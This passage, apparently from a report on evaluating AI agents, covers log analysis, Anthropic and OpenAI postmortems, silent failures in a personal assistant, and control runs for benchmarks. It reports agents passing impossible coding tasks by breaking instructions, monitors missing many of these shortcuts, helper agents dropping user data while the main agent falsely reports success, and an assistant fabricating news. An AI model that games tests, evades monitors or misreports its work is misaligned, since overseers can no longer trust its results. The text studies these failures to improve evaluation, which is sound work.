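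All these experiments rely on restoring the earlier state correctly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp point out that several existing methods rerun from an earlier point without reporting how closely the restored state matches the original. In one of their tests, they also restored the position in the stream of random numbers, and all 24 cases then matched the live run. The simulated shop has no such hidden state, but a real product may depend on other companies' websites, which nobody can restore to an earlier state.

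The method also works best on failures that happen nearly every time. Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely recovered when they replayed it. They also tried to collect failures from a stronger agent, which passed 92% of its first attempts, but found only three repeated failures in 210 attempts. The agent succeeded in 60 to 80% of the replays for each of the three, so none qualified. An engineer can learn very little from five continuations of failures like these. To reliably detect an improvement in the success rate from 70% to 90%, they would need about 60 continuations with the new action and 60 with the original.

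Knowing that a run failed can also help a model diagnose it. In another test, models watched the same runs one step at a time, without knowing how they would end, and could replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 30.6. It tended to intervene early, often by making the agent read something, but the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. The other three models that took both tests showed no clear difference.

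### The case for reading logs

Kirgis and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate an agent credibly without analysing its logs. People use a score to decide whether an agent is capable, will be useful, and is safe, but a pass or fail can't support all three judgments. For example, a coding agent that makes a small syntax error gets the same fail as one that deletes a whole branch of the code.

They propose four principles. The first is to decide what the analysis is for, because this determines which errors matter. Someone looking for cases where an agent deleted a database should avoid missing any, since a person can easily dismiss a few false alarms. Someone estimating how often agents skip a check has to worry about both missed cases and false alarms. The second is to make sure the log contains the information needed to answer the question. A reader can't tell whether an agent broke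 its instructions if the log leaves them out.

The third is to write down exact rules for labelling a behaviour and compare the labels with human ones, preferably on logs not used to write the rules. The fourth is to relate the labels to the results. An evaluator who finds that agents often take shortcuts should check how many of the runs with shortcuts passed, because shortcuts in failed runs don't raise the score. Kirgis and colleagues also warn against claiming, without an experiment, that a behaviour caused a result. For instance, agents may check their work more often on hard tasks, which would make checking look harmful.

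One of the three objections they answer is that better benchmarks would make log analysis unnecessary. They reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. SWE-bench Verified supports this reply, since engineers screened its tasks and still let faulty ones through. The benchmark does need repairing, but someone has to find the faults first, and logs are a good place to look.

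Another objection is that only results matter, so a success by an unexpected route is still a success. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not carry over. This reply is convincing when the agent found the answers online or got its total right by luck, but less so when it recovered from a broken tool. It would also be stronger with evidence that scores corrected using logs predict performance in real use better than the original scores.

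The last objection is that language models have to read most of the logs, so evaluators would have to evaluate those models too, which is expensive. The reply is that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is easier than doing the task, and that reading logs closely costs less than running more tests. That is reasonable for narrow questions, but Advani's judges couldn't reliably tell whether an agent had finished its task, even with a full description of the task. In the airline study, the two LLM judges found 23 and 24 of the 25 faulty tasks, but about a third of GPT-5's reports and a quarter of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were wrong. Checking every report by hand is practical for 50 tasks but not for thousands of runs a day.

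## Case reports from AI products in use

A company that runs a popular AI product has far more logs than people can check by hand, and privacy rules limit which ones its engineers may open. When the product gets worse, the first sign is often a wave of complaints. Some companies then publish their findings in a report called a postmortem. These reports describe faults that nobody planted and the tests that failed to detect them.

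### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

In early August 2025, some users began complaining about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic couldn't at first tell these complaints from the usual mix of feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent. An early public notice, which the programmer Simon Willison quoted, admitted to lower quality in Claude Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours and in the older Opus 4. The full report in September described three bugs in the software that serves the models:

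| Bug | Began | What went wrong | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | August 5 | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | September 4 |
| Corrupted output | August 25 | Servers sometimes favoured tokens that didn't fit, such as Thai characters in an English reply | September 2 |
| Sampling | August 25–26 | The most probable next token sometimes disappeared from the candidates | September 4–12 |

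At first, 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong type of server. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

The routing was also "sticky", so if one message went to a wrong server, the follow-ups probably did too. If each request had instead had a separate 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of at least one misrouting, but rarely more than two. Sticky routing concentrated the problem on fewer people, who got worse answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing, so users' reports contradicted each other.

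### An old workaround that masked a compiler bug

The sampling bug was in the last stage of generating text. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. To avoid nonsense, the software first discards unlikely tokens by keeping the most probable ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.99. This requires ranking the tokens. On Google's TPUs, Anthropic splits each model across many chips, so the ranking has to combine results from several of them.

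In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, the setting at which the model should always choose that token. Its engineers added a workaround.

Anthropic later traced the problem to rounding. The model computes probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, could run some operations at 32 bits to save time. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4010 and 0.4005. At 32 bits, the first is higher. In Anthropic's 16-bit format, both round to 0.4004, so they tie. If one operation runs at 32 bits and another at 16, they may disagree about which token is most probable, and that token can be dropped.

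In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to remove this mismatch. Since the cause seemed to be gone, the engineers removed the December workaround, which exposed a second bug that it had also been masking. To save time, the software used an approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. Mistakes near the bottom of that list are acceptable because they hardly matter, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations the method returned completely wrong results and could drop the top token.

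A correct repair also made the forecasting model's results worse, because training had adapted its weights to sales figures in cents. In this case, engineers had compensated for the fault without knowing it.

The bug was also hard to reproduce. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic first saw the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5, then noticed complaints about Opus 3 that matched it. The company could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor and wrong ones on a TPU. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which had become fast enough to use.

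### Why the tests missed the bugs

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It says these checks missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Suppose the sampling bug makes a coding agent type a wrong symbol in a script. The script crashes, and the agent reads the error message, corrects the symbol and passes the test. The benchmark records an ordinary pass, but a user would see a strange mistake and wait longer for the result. Occasionally, the agent wouldn't recover.

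This explanation is plausible, but Anthropic doesn't report how often Claude recovered or how it scored on the faulty servers. The explanation also fits some of the bugs better than others. A stray Thai word is an isolated mistake, whereas a misrouted conversation usually stayed on the wrong server. Anthropic's earlier tests may have missed the misrouting simply because they mostly bypassed the faulty routing, so Claude had nothing to recover from. One of the remedies Anthropic promised was to run evaluations continuously on its real production systems to catch faults like this one.

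Another reason Anthropic gives is that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. *LLM regression testing* (Arnob, 2026) shows how noisy scores can be. One unchanged model took the same 150 maths problems ten times and scored between 81.3% and 86.0%. In 22% of the pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least three points, which could be mistaken for a real decline. When Arnob compared the runs problem by problem, no pair differed significantly.

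Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected the increase with a routine change made that day.

Engineers could have sent the same requests to Claude on different platforms and compared the responses. Amazon's Bedrock service also runs Claude, and according to Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, two of the three bugs never reached it. The third affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests there, so Bedrock would have given engineers an almost fault-free version for comparison.

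### Claude Code in spring 2026

Seven months later, Anthropic published another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). This time the problems came from three changes to the scaffold, and the models and servers were working properly.

The first change was deliberate. On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning could make the program look frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting had slightly lower quality and much shorter waits. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting more visible, but most people kept the default, and on April 7 the company reversed the change. Its tests had correctly detected the drop in quality, but Anthropic had misjudged how much the drop would matter to users.

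The second was a bug. Claude Code normally includes the model's earlier reasoning in every request, so the model has a record of why it made its previous edits. To make this cheaper, the servers cache recent conversations and delete the cached copies after a period of inactivity. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change for sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The cached copy would be gone by then, so the program was supposed to drop the old reasoning once to make the next request smaller. Instead, it dropped the reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, the program dropped even the reasoning from the current turn.

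Suppose that in the March job the agent notices that the file reader stops at 1,000 rows and decides to read the second half another way. The user goes to lunch and comes back. After another turn or two, the agent can still see its tool calls but can no longer see why it distrusted the file reader, so it may well use the file reader again.

The model kept working and gave no error. Users said it was forgetful, repeated itself, and made odd choices of tools. Because the program kept changing the conversation, the servers also couldn't reuse their cached copies of it. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits faster than expected.

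Two unrelated changes at first kept Anthropic staff from reproducing the bug. One was an internal experiment with message queues. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff didn't see it even when they tested the public version. The bug also appeared only after an hour's pause. It got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released the fix on April 10.

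The third change, made on April 16, was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in the final reply. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

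Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks or the margin of error for the 3% drop. A team that tests many lines on many evaluations will find a few drops of that size by chance. Chance is less likely here because two models showed the same drop, though something unusual about that evaluation might have affected both.

Anthropic also gave its automatic code reviewer the changes that had caused the trouble. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the caching bug and Opus 4.6 didn't. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one bug, which people had already found. Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on harmless changes.

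### What users found out for themselves

Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix these problems. The most detailed public evidence came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD. According to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, Laurenzo filed a public complaint on April 2, before Anthropic had reversed any of the changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that her complaint drew on 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and that she found Claude had shifted from researching code before editing it to editing first.

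The complaint gave better evidence of the change than of its cause. It also counted blocks of reasoning in the files on Laurenzo's own computers, but Anthropic had recently stopped showing that reasoning by default. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, writing as bcherny, replied that this only changed the display and didn't affect how much the model reasoned. gu-log's *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (2026) explains that no one could tell from the local files what had happened on Anthropic's servers. The tool calls are better evidence because they stay in the log even when the reasoning is hidden.

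The dates don't fully match either. In the title, Laurenzo blamed updates in February, but the earliest change in Anthropic's report is from March 4. The report may leave out an earlier cause, or Laurenzo may have placed the start of the decline too early. Even so, Willison (2026) concluded that the many complaints were "grounded in real problems".

Fortune (2026) quotes users who felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's earlier responses. Such distrust can make user reports less useful for detecting faults, since people who expect to be ignored may cancel their subscriptions instead of sending a reproducible example.

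### The Codex investigation and the bug it missed

OpenAI received a similar wave of complaints about Codex around the launch of its GPT-5-Codex model in September 2025. The company's usage and main product figures showed no immediate sign of a problem, but it assigned a team to investigate full-time. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team moved all employees to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. The team also improved the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware that had handled the conversation.

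The team found several small causes but no single large one. A bug in how the software restricted the model's choice of tokens could make a reply switch languages mid-sentence, and it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The model scored slightly lower on tests when it ran on some older hardware. Codex summarises a long conversation when it runs out of room, and in tests its performance fell with each summary. Users were having more of these long sessions, so they could have experienced a decline even if the software had stayed the same.

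The team checked other suspected causes but confirmed none of them. It reviewed more than 100 changes to the software between Codex and the model and found only two extra line breaks in the prompt, which made no difference. It also tested every version of the command-line program from 0.40 onwards and reported no decline.

One of those versions, 0.43.0, had introduced a bug that the investigation didn't find. John Zachary Fitch describes it in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*. Codex runs each tool as a separate program. On some computers, particularly ones set up for scientific work, these programs use settings called environment variables to find fast mathematical libraries. As a security precaution, Codex began deleting some of these variables when it started. A tool that couldn't find its fast library might use a slow one instead, or do the work on the ordinary processor instead of the GPU.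 The results were still correct, and often there was no error message.

Fitch, an outside developer, reported the cause on January 8, 2026, more than three months after the first affected version came out. OpenAI merged a fix the next day. In Fitch's test, a calculation that took 0.239 seconds with the variables took 2.71 seconds without them, about 11 times as long. Fitch also mentioned slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for GPU work but gave no detailed timings.

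The text of OpenAI's fix cites Fitch's report and one other. It confirms that deleting the variables can cause "significant performance issues", but not how large the slowdowns were or how many people they affected. Fitch's account is partly an advertisement for Fitch's skills, with a section addressed to recruiters, so its claims about the size and reach of the problem need more support than its claim about the cause.

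The bug was easy to miss. The faulty code didn't run in debug builds, the versions engineers use to look for bugs. According to Fitch, it also ran before logging started and affected only computers with certain setups. A test that counts solved tasks wouldn't show that a correct answer arrived late, unless the task had a time limit.

OpenAI's conclusion may still be right. The complaints began around September 15, two weeks before the first affected version, so this bug can't have caused the early ones. Tibo also mentions that the model sometimes retried tasks with longer and longer time limits. Slow libraries could have caused some of these retries, but neither account shows that they did.

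What an investigation proves by finding nothing depends on how likely it was to find a fault that was really there. Let p be the probability of a hidden fault before the investigation, and d the probability that the investigation would detect it. If it finds nothing, the probability of a fault is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose a fault is as likely as not before an investigation, so p is 0.5. If the investigation would find 90% of such faults and finds nothing, the probability of a fault falls to 9%. If it would find only 30% of them, the probability falls to 41%. If none of the tests can reach the fault, d is zero and the probability stays at 50%.

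A single investigation can also have a high d for one kind of fault and a low d for another. OpenAI's team was well placed to find a model that switched into Korean, because users could see the switch and send in the conversation. The team was much less likely to find a slowdown that occurred only on certain computers and left no message. A company can estimate d by planting known faults in advance and counting how many its engineers find.

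### An assistant that turned its errors into news

In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied silent failures in a much smaller system, a personal assistant that Wu owns and operates. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, including some that summarize Wu's notes and send the summaries by messaging app. It had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 other checks. Over eight weeks in spring 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which part of the system failed while all the automatic indicators stayed normal.

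In one, a nightly job searched about 290 notes for common themes. A malformed character cut off a request to the model, and the software returned an error message. The job wrote its error messages to the same place as its results, so the next program saved this one as if it were a finding. A model then had to find a theme in the saved material, which was now full of error messages. It wrote an analysis of a nonexistent "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, and the assistant sent this to Wu as a routine digest. The most important repair was to send error messages to a separate place, which took a few characters of code.

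In another incident, a system alert stayed in the assistant's chat history, and when Wu asked an unrelated question about software design thirty-six minutes later, the model told Wu to give a system program full access to the disk. In a third, the assistant announced the public release of a software version that existed only in Wu's notes.

These are fabrications, and they begin when a system takes in bad input without reporting it, as Kaynar and colleagues saw in single agents. The chain of programs makes the problem worse because, once one program has saved an error message as data, the model that reads it may have no sign that a request failed, and the reader of the digest sees only fluent text.

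Some of the failures didn't depend on a language model. For months, 67 of the automatic checks always passed because the program that ran them didn't read the field containing their code, so it ran nothing. A backup failed for 60 days because the operating system had blocked access to the disk. The operating system had also blocked the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty results as normal.

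Wu estimates that people reading the output caught about 70% of the silent failures, typically because a digest looked shallow or never arrived. Unit tests caught almost none, but this reflects how Wu chose the incidents, since a fault that a test catches before release never becomes a silent failure. The 70% covers only faults that had already passed the tests.

Wu calls the shares qualitative, so the figure isn't a precise count. The person doing the reading had built the system and set aside half an hour a week to look for problems, whereas most customers wouldn't know what a good digest should contain. The study also leaves out failures nobody noticed by the end, which are likely to include the most believable fabrications.

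Wu also found that the automatic checks would have fully caught none of the first 15 incidents and given some warning of two. In 12 cases, the checks didn't cover that kind of problem at all. The checks that Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 if they happened again, but that gives little indication of how well they would catch new faults.

Wu also had a language model criticise the previous day's output. It found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in its own code, but it once reported that a complete text had been cut off.

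The study covers one system with one human operator, so its percentages may not apply elsewhere. Wu and Claude classified the incidents, and Claude also helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. No independent reader checked the classification, but others could do so because the reports and code are public.

### Complaints that remain unproven

Users reported real faults in all these products, but they also often complain when nobody can establish a fault. In 2023, users accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied making significant changes to its models after release, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. A user who gets three bad answers in a row may have hit a fault, been unlucky, or started giving the model harder work.

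Outside trackers try to settle such questions by running the same test every day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, one tracker gives Claude Code 50 tasks a day and counts a daily change as significant only if it reaches about 13.8 points. It would usually miss a drop of the size that Anthropic blamed on its length limit. Trackers can still prompt people to disclose faults. In a January 2026 discussion of a tracker, Thariq Shihipar, then on the Claude Code team, confirmed that the company had introduced a harness fault on January 26 and reversed it two days later.

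In October 2026, just after announcing his departure from the team, Shihipar publicly asked whether Opus 5.5 had become "dumber". His post had more than 900,000 views within about a day. Tech Trenches checked the complaint against LiveNerf, a tracker that runs the same 78 questions on Opus 5.5 every day, with a second model as a control. LiveNerf showed no change, but its finished results ended the day before the post. It also keeps the reasoning effort fixed, so it couldn't have detected a change like the one in March.

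A month later, several developers accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their work, which Anthropic denies. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) describes the most detailed case, from the dating company Keeper. According to Keeper, an engineering lead told Claude to keep all its members' preferences about looks unless they hurt accuracy. Helper agents working for Claude then removed the preferences about skin tone, and one of them called ethnicity a "protected trait". Claude later drafted a message saying that every preference was included. Keeper says that about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost all of those preferences.

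If that account is accurate, Claude's message falsely reported success, and the company had good reason to complain. The account is much weaker evidence of sabotage, because the log might look the same if the main agent had lost track of what its helpers had done. Keeper's chief executive had also asked a rival model, Google's Gemini 4 Neon, to check whether Claude had sabotaged the code, which was a leading question. Neon summarised the timeline that Keeper published.

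### What companies choose to publish

Postmortems explain causes in more detail than almost any other evidence. A benchmark can show that a score fell by three points, but engineers with access to the code can find the change that caused the drop, reverse that change and see if the problem goes away. Wu's reports also distinguish the event that triggered a failure from the design that spread it and the gap that hid it.

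Case reports are much less useful for estimating how common such faults are. Anthropic says it doesn't typically share this much technical detail and did so because of the scope and complexity of the problem. Faults that tests catch before release, or that users never notice, rarely get a public report. Published cases mostly describe faults that the tests missed and users found, so they can't show that tests usually miss faults or that users usually find them.

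The company also decides how to explain what it did. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand and that it dropped old reasoning from idle sessions to make them faster and cheaper for users to resume. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspects the real aim was to cut Anthropic's own costs. Outsiders can't verify the motive. The cause of the Codex slowdown, which an outsider found, is easier to check because the code is public.

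Anthropic has since described how it reviews changes to Claude Code. Claude now writes about 90% of the code, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) quotes the company as saying that nobody keeps the whole program in mind. A Japanese summary, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, reports that at least one person must now approve changes to caching and system prompts, the sources of two of the spring problems. Between June and September 2026, the number of changes more than doubled, while the share that engineers later reversed fell by more than 40%. But engineers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem, so by this measure the change that introduced the bug discarding Claude's reasoning would have counted as a success for its first two weeks.

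## Control runs that test the evaluation itself

Anthropic's tests missed bugs that users noticed, and OpenAI's investigation of Codex missed a slowdown. An evaluator can look for such blind spots in advance with control runs, in which the test is given something that should produce a known result. For the March job, where the right total is $84,000, the controls might look like this:

| Control run | Expected result | What another result suggests |
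|---|---|---|
| Submit the total worked out by hand | Pass | The answer key or the grader is wrong |
| Submit nothing | Fail | The grader accepts an empty answer |
| Delete half of the sales file for good | Fail | The agent guessed, remembered or found the answer |
| Make the file reader drop rows in a known share of runs | A lower score | The agent recovers, or the test is too noisy |
| Test the same agent twice | Nearly the same score | Luck or changed conditions affect the score |

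### Reference solutions

A reference solution is one the evaluator knows to be correct, so it should always pass. If it fails, an agent's failure on that task is only weak evidence that the agent's solution is wrong.

Running a reference solver also makes a low score easier to interpret. On the hardest memory tasks in *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), a benchmark for scientific discovery agents, one model succeeded in 27 of 252 episodes and another in 5 of 112. The benchmark's reference solver succeeded 92% of the time, so broken tasks can't explain most of the models' failures.

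A task can also break after its release. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 percentage points. Rerunning reference solutions every few months should reveal such damage.

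For coding tasks taken from real projects, the control takes little work because the developer's own fix can serve as the reference. For other tasks, somebody has to write a solution. The control won't detect overly narrow tests if they come from the same fix as the reference. The original developer's patch would always pass the Pylint tests that required a particular function name. Similarly, if the same person used the broken file reader to produce both the March answer key and the reference solution, both would give $51,000. A second solution by someone who hasn't seen the first is a better check, but it takes more work.

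### An agent that does nothing

An agent that submits an empty answer should fail. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent scores 38% on the airline half of τ-bench, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

The reason is that 38% of the airline tasks are requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that does nothing passes. Leaving the booking alone is the right outcome, but the score doesn't distinguish an agent that read the ticket rules from one that read nothing. The GPT-4o agent scored below 38%, so it must have failed some of these tasks.

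Kirgis and colleagues found that errors and ambiguities in the same airline test led it to understate agents' consistent success by nearly half. A test can therefore score an agent that does nothing too high and a capable one too low.

This control takes minutes and needs no calls to a model, but an empty answer can't reveal that a grader rewards useless activity or that agents can get at the test files. In another 2% of the airline tasks, the grader only looks for a piece of text in the reply, so an agent that copies out the whole database passes those too. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, didn't properly separate agents from its test files, so an agent could score 100% without solving a single task.

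### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to address problems like these, drawing on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier research and their own experience. It covers task validity (an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested), outcome validity (a pass should mean that the agent solved the task) and reporting. One item is to provide a reference solver.

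Of ten popular benchmarks examined, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in reporting. These counts don't show how much each flaw matters. In WebArena, a test of web browsing, the flaws raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. In KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, they raised the share of code marked correct by about 31 percentage points.

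The best evidence that the checklist helps comes from CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its grader counted one type of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in a log, even if the command had never run. Agents passed another type so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a bug, and they found a shortcut in the environment. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points. However, this is one benchmark, and a checklist mostly finds the kinds of flaws its writers already knew about.

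### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

A pass on an impossible task is a sign that something is wrong. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) made impossible versions of tasks from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, by either changing one test's expected result to contradict the task description or adding a test that contradicted an existing one. The agents could see the tests and were told to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any contradiction. They could therefore pass only by breaking these instructions.

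GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On the contradictory tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Pass rates were generally lower on LiveCodeBench, which has smaller tasks, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one changed test there.

The pass rate depends heavily on the setup. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still passed 33%. On the SWE-bench versions, giving the models an explicit way to stop and ask for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary tasks.

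These rates could help to correct an ordinary score. In the earlier formula, g was the chance of passing a task that the system can't really do. If no fault is disrupting the runs, the share of tasks it can do is

c = (P − g) / (1 − g)

An agent that passes 70% of ordinary tasks and 25% of impossible ones would have a c of 0.45 / 0.75, or 60%. This is the lucky system from the earlier table, which we couldn't identify from its score alone. But the correction assumes that an agent treats an impossible task like one that is merely too hard for it. An agent may stop when it notices a contradiction, yet take a shortcut on a hard task where nothing looks wrong. The evaluator also has to measure g with the same prompt and test access as in the ordinary tasks, since both can change g substantially.

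Producing the tasks took little effort because a language model wrote the changes, but some changes didn't make the task impossible. To find these, Zhong and colleagues ran the original fix and an empty patch on every altered SWE-bench task. Both should have failed, and they removed the tasks where either passed, which were 8.8% of those with a single changed test and 3.4% of those with contradictory tests. They couldn't run this check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions, so a few tasks that were still possible could account for part of GPT-5's 2.9% pass rate there.

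All the models date from 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones. GPT-5.2 more recently passed some almost impossible SWE-bench Verified tasks, but this suggested it had memorised the solutions, which is a different problem from breaking instructions.

Every pass on an impossible task breaks the instructions, so evaluators can also use the logs to test a monitor. LLM monitors caught 86 to 89% of these passes on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench. An evaluator relying on such a monitor for long coding tasks could miss about half of the shortcuts.

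### Planted regressions

A regression is a change that makes a system worse. An evaluator can check whether an evaluation would detect one by making a test copy of the system worse by a known amount.

The simplest control run changes only the final answers. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its tasks, and the evaluator replaces a random 10% of its answers with wrong ones. The score should fall by 8 points, to 72%. If it doesn't fall at all in a large test, the grader may be accepting wrong answers, or the harness may be grading old files.

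Damaging a tool tests more of the system, because the agent has a chance to recover. If the file reader fails in 10% of runs and the score falls by 2 points instead of the 8 expected without recovery, the agent recovered from about three quarters of the failures. But by the earlier formula, detecting a 2-point drop takes about 6,300 tasks for each version, so a small test would probably not detect it.

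Planted faults can also give a rough estimate of how many natural ones remain. Suppose engineers plant 20 faults, and the evaluation catches 5 of them along with 10 natural faults. If natural faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the evaluation has caught about a quarter of them too, so there are about 40 in all and about 30 are still hidden.

Chance alone makes this estimate very uncertain. With 5 catches out of 20, the true catch rate could be from about 9% to 49%, which would put the total between about 20 and 115.

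The assumption is a bigger problem. Engineers can only plant faults they think of, and these are often small changes in one place. Natural faults may need an unusual combination of conditions, like the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour's pause. Natural faults still in a product have also survived earlier tests, so they are likely to be harder to find than average. If the evaluation catches natural faults half as often as planted ones, the total is 80.

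Gwardys's results for training bugs show how wrong the estimate can be. The torchtest2 tool caught 78% of planted bugs, but Gwardys judged that it could catch at most 3 of another team's 18 errors. If it caught all three, the same calculation would give a total of about four errors instead of 18.

Engineers can make the test more realistic by planting copies of faults that caused trouble in the past. But people found all of those faults, so the test may still leave out the faults that are hardest to detect.

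### Comparing two versions task by task

An evaluator who gives two versions of a system the same tasks can compare the results one task at a time. In this invented example, both versions attempt 500 tasks:

| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 380 | 30 |
| Old version fails | 10 | 80 |

The old version passes 410 tasks (82%) and the new one 390 (78%). If the evaluator compares only these totals, as if each version had attempted different tasks, they would expect a gap this large by chance about 11% of the time.

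But 460 of the tasks gave the same result for both versions, so only the other 40 help show which is better. If the versions were equally good, each of those 40 would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. Forty tosses split 30 to 10 or more unevenly only about 0.2% of the time, so the new version is very probably worse.

The number of tasks needed depends on d, the share of tasks whose result changes:

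n ≈ 7.8 × d / drop²

With d at 8% and a drop of 4 points, as in the table, the evaluator needs about 390 tasks. Comparing the totals of two separate sets of tasks would take about 1,570 tasks for each version. The saving disappears if the two versions' results are unrelated, because the result would then change on about 32% of the tasks.

On real benchmarks, different models can solve and miss many of the same tasks. In *AutoformBench* (2026), nine models attempted 341 tasks translating advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check. All nine solved 129 of the tasks and none solved 59. In the median pair of models, the higher-scoring one missed only two tasks that the other solved. If it also solved 12 that the other missed, it would lead by just three percentage points, but chance would produce such an uneven split only about 1.3% of the time.

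Results can also change by chance from run to run. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark with seven models and five runs per task, only 26 of the 699 combinations of model and task earned full credit every time, and 14 earned nothing every time. The benchmark gives partial credit, so some of the others may have earned the same partial score in every run. An evaluator can measure the effect of chance by running the same version twice and comparing the results. Chance should raise and lower scores about equally often, so it doesn't favour either version when two are compared, but it increases the number of tasks needed to detect a difference between them.

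Related questions also complicate the statistics. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) tested successive versions of a small model on an exam whose questions came from 25 templates. A model that learns to handle one template may improve on all the questions from it at once, so its results on those questions aren't independent. The study therefore grouped questions by template when it calculated its margins of error. It also ran four series of models on the same exam, but did not treat their combined results as a formal test because those results weren't independent either.

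Paired comparison requires almost nothing extra if the evaluator keeps each task's result and runs both versions under the same conditions. It can't detect a fault that affects both versions equally. It can also make a fault in the harness look like a difference in ability, as with the newer model whose smaller database queries happened to avoid a defect.

### Repeated runs and close variants

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

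As with pass^k, much of this drop comes from the stricter rule. A model that is right 97% of the time would get all four of four independent questions right only 89% of the time.

The test also doesn't use a fair sample of easy questions. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so error rates on ordinary easy questions are probably lower. The test doesn't involve tools or multiple steps, so it can't show how consistent an agent would be.

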